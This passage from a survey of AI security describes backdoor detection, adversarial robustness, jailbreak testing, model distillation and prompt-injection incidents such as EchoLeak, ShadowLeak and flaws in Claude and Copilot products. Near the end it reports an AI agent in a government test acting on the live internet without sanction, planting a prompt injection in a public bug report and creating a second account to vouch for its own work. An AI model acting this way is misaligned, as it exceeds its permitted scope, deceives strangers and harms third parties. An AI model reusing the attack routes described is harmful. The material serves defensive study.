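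*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied another method to two models with backdoors made by other teams. The method found text closely related to each trigger, but none of that text set off the hidden behaviour. An investigator would have a good clue about where to look but no proof of a backdoor.

A company can also monitor a model's internal signals during use to catch the trigger when it appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors called linear probes scored above 99% at recognising when a model was about to misbehave, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The models were versions of those in *Sleeper Agents*, and some of the probes worked without any examples of the trigger. But an attacker who knew about a probe might train a backdoor to avoid it, and the same signal may not exist in other model families.

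*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the switch. Researchers could suppress the switch by removing certain other features. Software that recognises a trigger could still halt the agent without repairing the model.

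All these methods need access to the model's internals, so customers who use a closed model over the internet have to rely on the developer to apply them. Even with full access, no scan can rule out every backdoor planted by a dishonest trainer, since the cryptographic proofs of undetectable backdoors cover at least some simple models.

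## Experiments on adversarial examples, jailbreaks and model copying

A model with clean training data and no backdoor is still vulnerable to attackers who control only its inputs after deployment. They can fool an image classifier, jailbreak a chatbot, or copy a model by collecting its answers.

### Broken defences against adversarial examples

Researchers described adversarial examples for modern image classifiers in 2013, and others soon proposed defences. Some trained a second program to spot altered images, and some cleaned up each image before classifying it. They usually tested these defences against existing attacks, and the results looked good.

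In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven had the same flaw, and the team defeated six of those completely and one partly. The usual attacks calculate how each pixel affects the model's answer. The flawed defences disrupted that calculation without making the model better at recognising altered images, so they gave little protection against other attacks.

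Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, called the contest between attacks and defences a "cat-and-mouse game" and noted that strong enough attackers had beaten most defences without a proof of robustness. Carlini helped lead the 2025 study that broke twelve defences for language models in much the same way.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training held up better than other defenses during this period. For each training image, the developer's software searches for the small alteration that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to label the altered image correctly. The software repeats the search as the model improves, so the model trains on new attacks rather than a fixed list. If each search takes ten steps, and each step requires about as much computation as an ordinary training step, adversarial training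 requires about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

The result of adversarial training is also hard to check. Cohen and colleagues point out that when an adversarially trained model classifies an altered image correctly, the developer usually learns only that one particular attack failed. A better attack might succeed on the same image.

Progress has been slow even on easy problems. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Ordinary models classify nearly all the unaltered photographs correctly. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record accuracy of about 74% under attack. They estimated that larger models would level off near 90%, roughly the same as people, because some of the altered images no longer look like their labelled categories.

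### A guarantee with a radius

Randomised smoothing offers a proof instead of a test result. Suppose a camera photographs a stop sign. The software makes many copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, and gives them all to an ordinary classifier. The final answer is whichever label the classifier gives most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that no alteration to the original photograph smaller than R can change this answer, where

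R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- R is the certified radius. To find the size of an alteration, square the change in each pixel value (on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white), add up the squares and take the square root.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on the same scale.
- pA is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label.
- pB is the probability that it gives a noisy copy the runner-up label.
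- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.64.

If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "stop sign" and 5% "speed limit", then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. An attacker could change one pixel by about 186 of the 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by about 6 levels each, and the answer would still be "stop sign".

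The proof works because altering the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the spread of the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how much the vote can change. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst classifier that could have produced the observed votes and found the smallest alteration that would change its answer, so nobody can certify a larger radius from the votes alone. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to large neural networks, which are too complicated for most other methods of proof.

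The software has to estimate pA and pB from a sample and allow for sampling error. If 1,000 noisy copies all received the same label, pA could still be as low as 0.997 at 95% confidence. With σ at 0.5, the certified radius would be about 1.4. Each certificate therefore takes many runs of the classifier and has a small, known chance of being wrong.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that the classifier labels correctly and for which no alteration within the radius can change the label.

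| Radius | The same size spread over 1,000 pixels | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 levels each | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 8 levels each | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 16 levels each | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 24 levels each | 12% | 44% |

These results date from 2019. In 2022 Carlini and other colleagues raised the figure for a radius of 0.5 to 71% by removing most of the noise from each copy before classifying it.

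### Stickers on road signs

The certificate covers only alterations that are small in total, so it doesn't cover a sticker. Suppose a photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels and a sticker on the sign covers 1,000 of them, or 2% of the picture. If the sticker changes each of those pixels by half the brightness range, the alteration's size is 0.5 × √1000, or about 15.8. That is more than five times the largest radius in the table, although a driver would still recognise the sign. Turning the camera slightly can also change thousands of pixel values by large amounts.

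Mathematicians have tried to cover more kinds of change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that certify differently shaped sets of alterations, as well as a series of negative results about the method. Every such certificate requires a mathematical description of the permitted changes, which is difficult to write for dirt, glare or tape that someone has applied.

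In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a research classifier read it as a speed limit sign in most frames of a video filmed from a moving car. For years, nearly all such tests used research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular cars, but most didn't carry over to the commercial systems, and overall they succeeded much less often than earlier research had suggested.

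One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attack that hides the sign for only part of the car's approach fails. This protection comes from the software around the classifier, and the classifier itself may still be just as easy to fool. It also doesn't stop an attack that makes a car detect a sign that isn't there, because the system may store the false sign too.

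### How long a jailbreak takes

Nobody has a similar certificate for jailbreaks. It would need a measure of how far apart two requests are, but two requests that differ by a single word can have opposite meanings. Theoretical results on filtering also suggest that no filter can catch everything and leave the model useful. Testers therefore measure how much work an attacker has to do.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, looking in particular for universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute reported finding one in every system it had tested. But it also found that experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later of two leading models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies,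 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gave the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one.

Seven hours is one working day for one expert, which would hardly stop a determined group. But it may well deter someone acting on impulse, and it gives the developer more time to notice a customer who keeps making suspicious requests. The comparison also covers only two models and the kind of misuse that developers have worked hardest to prevent. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The UK government also noted when it announced the report that protection still varied between companies.

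Models with published weights were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. This is to be expected, because a company can add filters to a closed model and suspend the accounts of people who misuse it, but can do neither once someone has downloaded a model.

Davies found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models (R² = 0.097). Prompt injection competitions had a similar result. Developers therefore can't expect the problem to go away as models get smarter. Davies attributes the improvement so far to some companies' engineering work on safeguards.

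Much of that work has gone into layers of classifiers that screen requests and answers. An attacker has to find a request that passes the screening, gets the main model to comply and produces an answthat the output classifier lets through. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But the failures are related, because a request that works against one language model often works against another.

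Anthropic published an early test of this approach in 2025, under the name Constitutional Classifiers. Of 10,000 automatically written jailbreak attempts, 86% worked on an unprotected model and 4.4% worked on the protected one, which refused only slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic then ran a public challenge, in which 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

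The number of expert hours measures the effort needed to find a jailbreak for the first time. If the finder publishes it, everyone else can use it within minutes, until the developer blocks it. Expert time is therefore a better guide to the danger from people working alone than to the danger from people who share their methods. It also depends on the tester, since a more talented expert, or an AI system searching automatically, might need much less time.

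### Why useful answers are easy to copy

Unlike a jailbreak, which gets a model to do something it shouldn't, model extraction works even when the model does exactly what its developer intended. Developers train a language model largely by showing it good answers and adjusting it until it produces similar ones. If a model writes a working program, a customer can run it and a competitor can use it as a training example, so improving the model's answers for customers also makes them more useful to competitors.

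Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when someone distils another company's model without permission, usually in breach of the terms of use.

A developer can withhold some of what a copier wants by releasing only summaries of a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text makes excellent training material because it shows how to solve a problem as well as the solution. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports Anthropic's measurements of the difference. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Training on summaries was less effective,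 but the model still did well. Without the same model's score before distillation, it is unclear how much of the 71.8% came from copying.

### Anthropic's accounts of copying

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities on a large scale. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts, one of which had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic also accused a larger rival, Alibaba, in a letter to US senators in June and again in a report in September.

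| Disclosed in 2026 | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for the three companies together |
| February | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | |
| June | Alibaba, April to June | nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | more than 3,500 |

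The June figures come from Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, and the September figures from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so the totals can't be added. The traffic in the September report peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If about 3,500 accounts produced it, each averaged around 850 exchanges a day, which is far more than one person would type but not unusual for a company that has built Claude into its software.

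That overlap with ordinary business is the main reason copying is hard to detect. Anthropic notes that a typical request from a copier can look harmless on its own, and that the signs of copying are high volume, repetition and a narrow focus on abilities worth training into another model. Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

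Even those signs may be missing when the requests come from real customers. In September, according to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and kept the replies as training data. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information, so the practice could also have harmed people who did not know that Claude was answering them.

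Most of the evidence for these accusations comes from Anthropic. It says it identified the companies in the February disclosure with high confidence, using network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and cites the campaigns to argue for US limits on selling advanced chips to China.

The US government has since backed the main accusation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies that had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*). The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, and they say distillation is the core of these companies' AI development.

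Some details of the advisory are wrong. It says that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its own R1 and V3. The models listed include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period ended and long after DeepSeek released R1. These errors don't refute the general accusation, but they are a reason for caution about the agencies' claims on how much copying contributed to each Chinese model.

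Chinese critics dispute that distillation is theft. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who says that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running argument over where standard practice ends and fraud begins. Fake accounts are strong evidence of fraud where Anthropic can show them, but they don't settle whether training on another model's answers is wrong in itself.

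### Making copying more expensive

Anthropic responded in February by building systems to detect coordinated accounts, sharing its findings with other AI companies and cloud providers, and tightening checks on applicants for educational, research and start-up accounts, which copiers had often used. The much larger Alibaba figures came after this. They may partly reflect better detection, but these first measures clearly didn't end the copying.

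A second round of defenses seems to have worked much better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, gives early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers collect by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more specific claim that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens".

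Anthropic uses three layers of defence against attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It has restricted access to the reasoning, for example by making one recent model's reasoning usable only by the organisation that requested it. Classifiers block extraction attempts, and also block fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. Anthropic places stricter usage limits on accounts that make repeated attempts and, since late September, has charged them for blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

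A 90% reduction would matter a great deal even though copying continues, because at the same rate of requests, a collection that used to take three months would take two and a half years. By then the copied model would be badly out of date. But the estimate includes only copying that Anthropic knows about. It also mainly concerns reasoning, and a copier can still collect ordinary answers, because those are what customers pay for.

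These defences also burden honest users. Some developers have had to change their software, and customers still pay for requests that are wrongly blocked. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and that companies have an incentive to do nothing because copiers are paying customers. It wants other AI developers to adopt similar defences, since copiers can otherwise switch to a model with weaker ones.

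The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, to make them less valuable as training data. This could work well against copiers who don't notice, though the agencies report that some already check the quality of the data they collect. It would be a serious problem for a legitimate customer wrongly suspected of copying, who may put slightly worse code into use without knowing to complain, as a blocked customer would.

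### Proof, measurement and deterrence

The maker of an image classifier can prove that small changes to a given photograph won't alter the classifier's answer. For stickers and bad weather, the maker can measure how often the classifier fails in road tests. Neither kind of evidence replaces the other, but road tests matter more to a buyer who needs a system to cope with vandalised signs.

A developer can measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks but can't guarantee it. If experts take seven hours to break a model, they may have missed a jailbreak that takes ten minutes. The measurement is still good enough to compare two models tested by the same people, and the developer can try to block each jailbreak the testers report.

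Deterrence is almost the only defense against model copying. A developer can count the requests it has traced to copiers, but it cannot show that the remaining requests are legitimate, and the model has no fault to repair. A developer that discovers a jailbreak can block it for everyone the next day, but banning all of a copier's accounts does not take back the answers the copier has already collected.

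## Attacks on deployed products: disclosed flaws and observed incidents

Tests and contests give a good idea of how easily an attacker could beat an AI system, but evidence of how often anyone tries has to come from products in everyday use. Most of that evidence consists of flaws that researchers reported before, as far as anyone knows, criminals had used them. In one respect these flaws are stronger evidence than a contest result, because the attack worked on a finished product with its usual safeguards on. The public record contains far fewer attacks by criminals, and the part AI played in them is often unclear.

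### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the employee's emails, files and chats. In 2025 the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending the employee an email. Aim Security named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft.

The attacker needed no account at the employee's company and no access to Copilot. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the employee only had to have Copilot switched on and use it occasionally. Security professionals call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to click a link or open an attachment. The leak happened later, when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot took in the attacker's email along with other material.

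Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, stored files, Teams chats and documents on internal sites. A malicious email to a finance director would have put much more at risk than the same email to an intern.

Microsoft entered the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711 and described it as "AI command injection". Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) dates the fix to May 2025 and the publication to 11 June. Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so Microsoft could fix it for every customer at once, whereas old flaws in ordinary software survive for years on machines that nobody updates. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that customers had to do nothing and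 that there was no evidence of malicious use.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, which counts as critical. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Both assumed that the attacker needs no privileges and no help from the user. Under the scoring formula, a flaw that only lets such an attacker read data gets 7.5. Microsoft also counted a slight ability to alter data and harm beyond the faulty component. The two may disagree about whether Copilot and the mailbox it reads are one system or two.

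The researchers got past several defences that Copilot already had: a classifier that looked for prompt injections in incoming text, a filter that removed some outside links from Copilot's answers, and browser rules that limited which websites the answers could load content from.

### Why the fix closed one path

*Compositional Threat Analysis* breaks EchoLeak into four parts: an email from outside, Copilot's access to company material, a model that followed instructions in the text it retrieved, and a web request that sent the data to the attacker. The attack needed all four, so a company can stop it by removing any one. Taking away the email or the company material would make Copilot nearly useless. Ordinary code can block the web request, but this closes only one route, and an attacker who finds another way to send data out can reuse the rest of the attack.

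EchoLeak is a prompt injection because of the remaining part of the flaw, the model's readiness to follow instructions in what it reads, and nobody knows how to remove that completely. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* puts EchoLeak in a general category for software that fails to neutralise "special elements" in the text it passes along, in the same family as SQL injection. In SQL the special elements are a short list of characters and keywords, but any ordinary sentence in an email to Copilot might work as an instruction.

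Other researchers soon found a similar attack, which they called ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail and the web, a single email could make it look for sensitive messages and send out what it found. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The data left from OpenAI's servers, not the victim's computer, so a company that carefully monitored its own network might have recorded nothing.

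Microsoft has had to repair Copilot again. On 7 May 2026 it published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory with the same title as the one for EchoLeak. The title alone doesn't show that this was another prompt injection, because information can leak for many reasons. Adam Gavish of Google's security team wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

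### The disclosures of July 2026

In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that had broken AI agents, each in a different way, within about ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, and an agent's memory. In her view, all four attacks show that once people give a model their email, their calendar, a memory and the power to act, attackers can exploit its mistakes.

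The browser flaw fits that pattern even though the attacker didn't have to deceive the model. Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that the extension didn't check whether a click came from the user, so any other extension in the same browser could start those tasks and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical for users who had let Claude act without asking. This confused deputy flaw has a conventional fix because software can check where a click came from.

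Willison described two other disclosures from the same month. In the first, Ayush Paul got Claude's ordinary chat product to reveal what it remembered about a user. Anthropic had tried to prevent attackers from getting Claude to put private data into a web address and open it, by letting Claude visit only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. But the rule made an exception for links on pages Claude had already visited, which Paul used to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the flaw itself. It paid no reward and removed the exception.

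The second affected Copilot for Word. Håkon Måløy found that when Copilot drew on a document containing hidden instructions to write a new one, those instructions could make it alter the new document and copy the instructions into it. Anyone who later used the new document as a source could pass them on, even if the attacker's original file was gone. Microsoft had 144 days to work on this before Måløy published, but according to Willison, it still had no mitigation that covered the full class of attack.

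In August, another group reported that it could recover the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which is what companies copying a model most want. The providers had been sending this reasoning to customers encrypted, but all the models in a family shared a key, and the researchers could get the weakest model to reveal what a stronger one had written. After the providers received the report, the researchers could no longer make the attack work.

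The flaws differ mainly in how much of the problem lies in ordinary code.

| Product | What an outsider could do | What a repair involves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | Read email, documents and calendar through another browser extension | Checking that clicks come from the user |
| Hidden reasoning from three providers | Recover text that the providers meant to keep secret | Changing how the providers protect the text |
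| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Obtain company material by sending an email | Breaking the chain, for example by blocking the exit |
| Claude chat | Learn personal details through a web page | Stricter rules on which addresses Claude may visit |
| Copilot for Word | Alter new documents and spread through them | Unclear, because reading and writing documents is Copilot's job |

The first two are conventional security bugs, which a company can fix permanently. For EchoLeak and Claude chat, the company can block the route by which data leaves, but the model remains as easy to mislead as before. The Word flaw is the hardest of the five to fix because Copilot does the damage by writing in a document, which is what the user asked it to do, so there is no suspicious route to block.

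### A perfect score and an 80% attack

A dispute about Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows that a product can do well on prompt injection tests and still be open to attack. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack it in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts, across 72 scenarios, succeeded against any of three Claude models. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans the following month.

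In late August Johann Rehberger, whom Willison considers one of the most credible researchers in the field, published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. The attack got the agent to run harmful code hidden among downloaded files. In a few runs Claude detected a problem and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of failure. A reader of Willison's account pointed out that the agent had never followed an instruction planted by the attacker, and Willison agreed that this was not a classic prompt injection. The agent misjudged what it was running, as a human programmer might. Trajectory Labs had tested for prompt injection, and even for that, zero successful attacks in 72 scenarios is consistent with a true failure rate of about 4% in similar scenarios.

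Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sealed-off environment with limited network access and no passwords or keys that an attacker would want. Willison has come to agree. He would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code's users, but wants more independent confirmation first.

### Planted text on the open web

People who were looking for flaws found all of these. To find out what other people are doing, researchers can search the web for text written to influence AI systems.

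Google did this on the largest scale in a study published in April 2026, which searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known patterns of injected text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* puts the archive at two to three billion pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections. The researchers then used the Gemini model and human reviewers to discard false alarms.

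False alarms were the main difficulty. Many of the matching pages were research papers, tutorials and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. At this scale, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless page in a million would still produce 2,000 to 3,000 false alarms every month.

Most of the genuine cases were fairly mild. SecurityWeek lists harmless pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site or improve its search ranking, and helpful guidance for agents, along with some malicious attacks. A small number tried to get an agent to send out private data, and a few tried to make it destroy something. Google did not see significant numbers of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025, which suggests that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale" (quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents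 Browsing the Web*).

According to a summary on daily.dev, malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many pages were involved. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated as agents become more useful targets and attackers automate their work.

A search for known patterns also misses new kinds of attack, so the finding of "low sophistication" may partly reflect the search method. Google knew there were injections on social media but left it for a separate study. The texts Google counted in the archive show only attempted attacks. It did not count the agents that read them or the people who lost something as a result.

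The security company Forcepoint published a report on web injections in the same week. Help Net Security presented the two reports together as evidence that the web was "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Forcepoint sells protection against such attacks, and its report is better evidence that these pages exist than of how common they are. Google's findings support the more modest claim that web injections are increasing but most are not dangerous.

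Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work had demonstrated these attacks in controlled settings. Their paper, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examines how common the attacks are on real websites and what they are for. It distinguishes between instructions from a site's owner, from its contributors and from outright adversaries. This distinction affects any count of attacks, because a newspaper that tells AI systems not to summarise its articles has planted an instruction in a web page, but few people would call it an attacker.

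Public measurements of company traffic are much harder to find than measurements of the web. A company's assistant mostly reads emails, shared documents and customer messages, none of which are in Common Crawl. An email provider could count the injections its filter catches, but would miss those that get through, which matter most. Someone sending an email can also choose the victim, whereas a website owner has to wait for an agent to visit. Rates on the open web could therefore be quite a bit higher or lower than rates in a finance department's inbox.

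Google's data also ends in February, and agents change quickly. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. If those tools work, a new scan might look considerably worse.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It may be the largest financial theft ever, and one of the company's AI tools was involved. Binance's later reports support a much narrower claim than that of commentators who quickly treated the theft as an AI attack.

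The FBI and the US Secret Service attributed the Binance theft to a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies the accusation. Binance published its first detailed account on 3 November, and the table is based on reports of that account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team. | The engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool |
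| September | A second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through interviews with a fake company and downloaded a test assignment containing malware. | None reported |
| 20 October | The hackers used the second engineer's computer to take control of two wallet developers' systems. | They used an internal Binance AI tool |
| 29 October | With stolen credentials, they ran a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. | None reported |

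The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that, in the last step, the hackers emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes, then moved on to others. The final unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

Several accounts blame AI more than this timeline supports. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, treats the June incident as the cause. ("Vibe coding" means letting an AI model write most of a program.) But according to the same article, the engineer followed a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a popular program for installing software. People were downloading tampered software from advertisements long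 before AI coding tools existed. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, opens by saying that the hackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets. In her own timeline, they used the tool to get into two developers' systems, then used stolen credentials and a script to get into the wallets nine days later.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the hack was new because Binance had AI tools for the hackers to use, not because the hackers had AI of their own. He describes every other step as classic hacking, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he says. He also thinks this is the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what hackers can do with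 a company's own AI tools.

The AI tool mattered at one of the four steps, but it was an important one. It took the hackers from a computer that couldn't empty the wallets to two that brought them much closer. They might have succeeded without it, since they already controlled an engineer's computer and had been patient, but nobody outside the investigation can say how much longer that would have taken or whether Binance would have caught them first.

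Prompt injection came up in discussion of the Binance cryptocurrency theft before Binance published its report. A day after the theft, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted a commentator who saw the theft as the start of a wave of AI hacking. On 2 November, *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), a column by a South Korean lawyer, described prompt injection at length but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed any use of AI. The report came out the next day, and the coverage of it does not mention prompt injection.

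The hackers didn't need prompt injection. They controlled the computer of an employee who presumably had permission to use the tool, so they could have typed their requests as that employee. If they did, even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have carried out their requests, because it could not have distinguished them from the employee. A limit on what the tool could do on any one employee's behalf would have helped.

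Based on public information, the hackers misused an AI tool through a stolen identity, and there is no good reason to count the theft as a prompt injection. They may also have planted text for the tool to read while it worked for someone else, but the evidence may no longer exist. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the hackers had used a self-destruct mechanism that erased their tools and traces as they went.

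The thieves then moved the money through about 12,000 wallets, switching to a new one every 25 seconds. Greig quotes Tom Robinson, co-founder of the tracing company Elliptic, who thought this was more likely ordinary automation under human supervision, though it looked to some like the work of an AI agent.

### Attacks that nobody counts

Case reports give the number of publicly known successful attacks, but not the number of attempts or the share of successful attacks that victims notice. Suppose that the public record for some year contained 100 successful prompt injections. The defences would be poor if attackers had made 1,000 attempts, but excellent if they had made ten million. If victims had noticed only one successful attack in ten, the true number of successes would be 1,000.

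Prompt injection is especially easy to miss. The victim of an attack like EchoLeak would still have every email and file, and would have seen Copilot answer a question. Microsoft's statement that it knew of no malicious use is some evidence that there was none, because the company runs the service and can search its records for a known attack. A customer hit by something like ShadowLeak would have had far fewer records to search.

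Failed attacks leave even less of a public trace. When a classifier blocks an email or a model ignores an instruction, nobody writes a case report. The injections that Google found on the web may have failed against every agent that read them. A list of incidents omits failed attacks, which makes defences look worse than they are. It also omits attacks that nobody noticed, which has the opposite effect, and the two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

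The number of disclosed flaws is also a poor guide to how many exist. Four disclosures in ten days could mean that agents were becoming less secure, or only that more people were examining them. Researchers concentrate on famous products and, to some extent, on the kinds of flaws that vendors reward them for finding.

Companies could give a better estimate of the total number of flaws by publishing the ones they find themselves. If a company's own team and outside researchers each found ten flaws and five were the same, there would probably be about 20 in all. If only one was the same, there would be closer to 100. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. Anthropic said it already knew about Paul's discovery, which is one such overlap, but a single case is far too few for an estimate. The method would also tend to underestimate the total, because both teams are likely to find the easy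 flaws first.

One incident in 2026 left a nearly complete record of the attacker's attempts, because the attacker was an AI agent in a test. In July, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents cybersecurity exercises with internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. Willison quotes its finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts at the exercises. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project, partly by planting a prompt injection in a public bug report for any coding agents that might be working on the project.

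The institute believes that the attempts failed and did no harm. It could reconstruct them in detail because it had the agent's logs, which included the creation of a second user account to vouch for the agent's own work. The project's maintainers saw only some bug reports, emails and comments sent under fake identities. If a criminal had been running the agent, the only report of the attack would have come from the maintainers, who might never have published one because the attack failed.

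## Surveys of security practice and why its immaturity favours attackers

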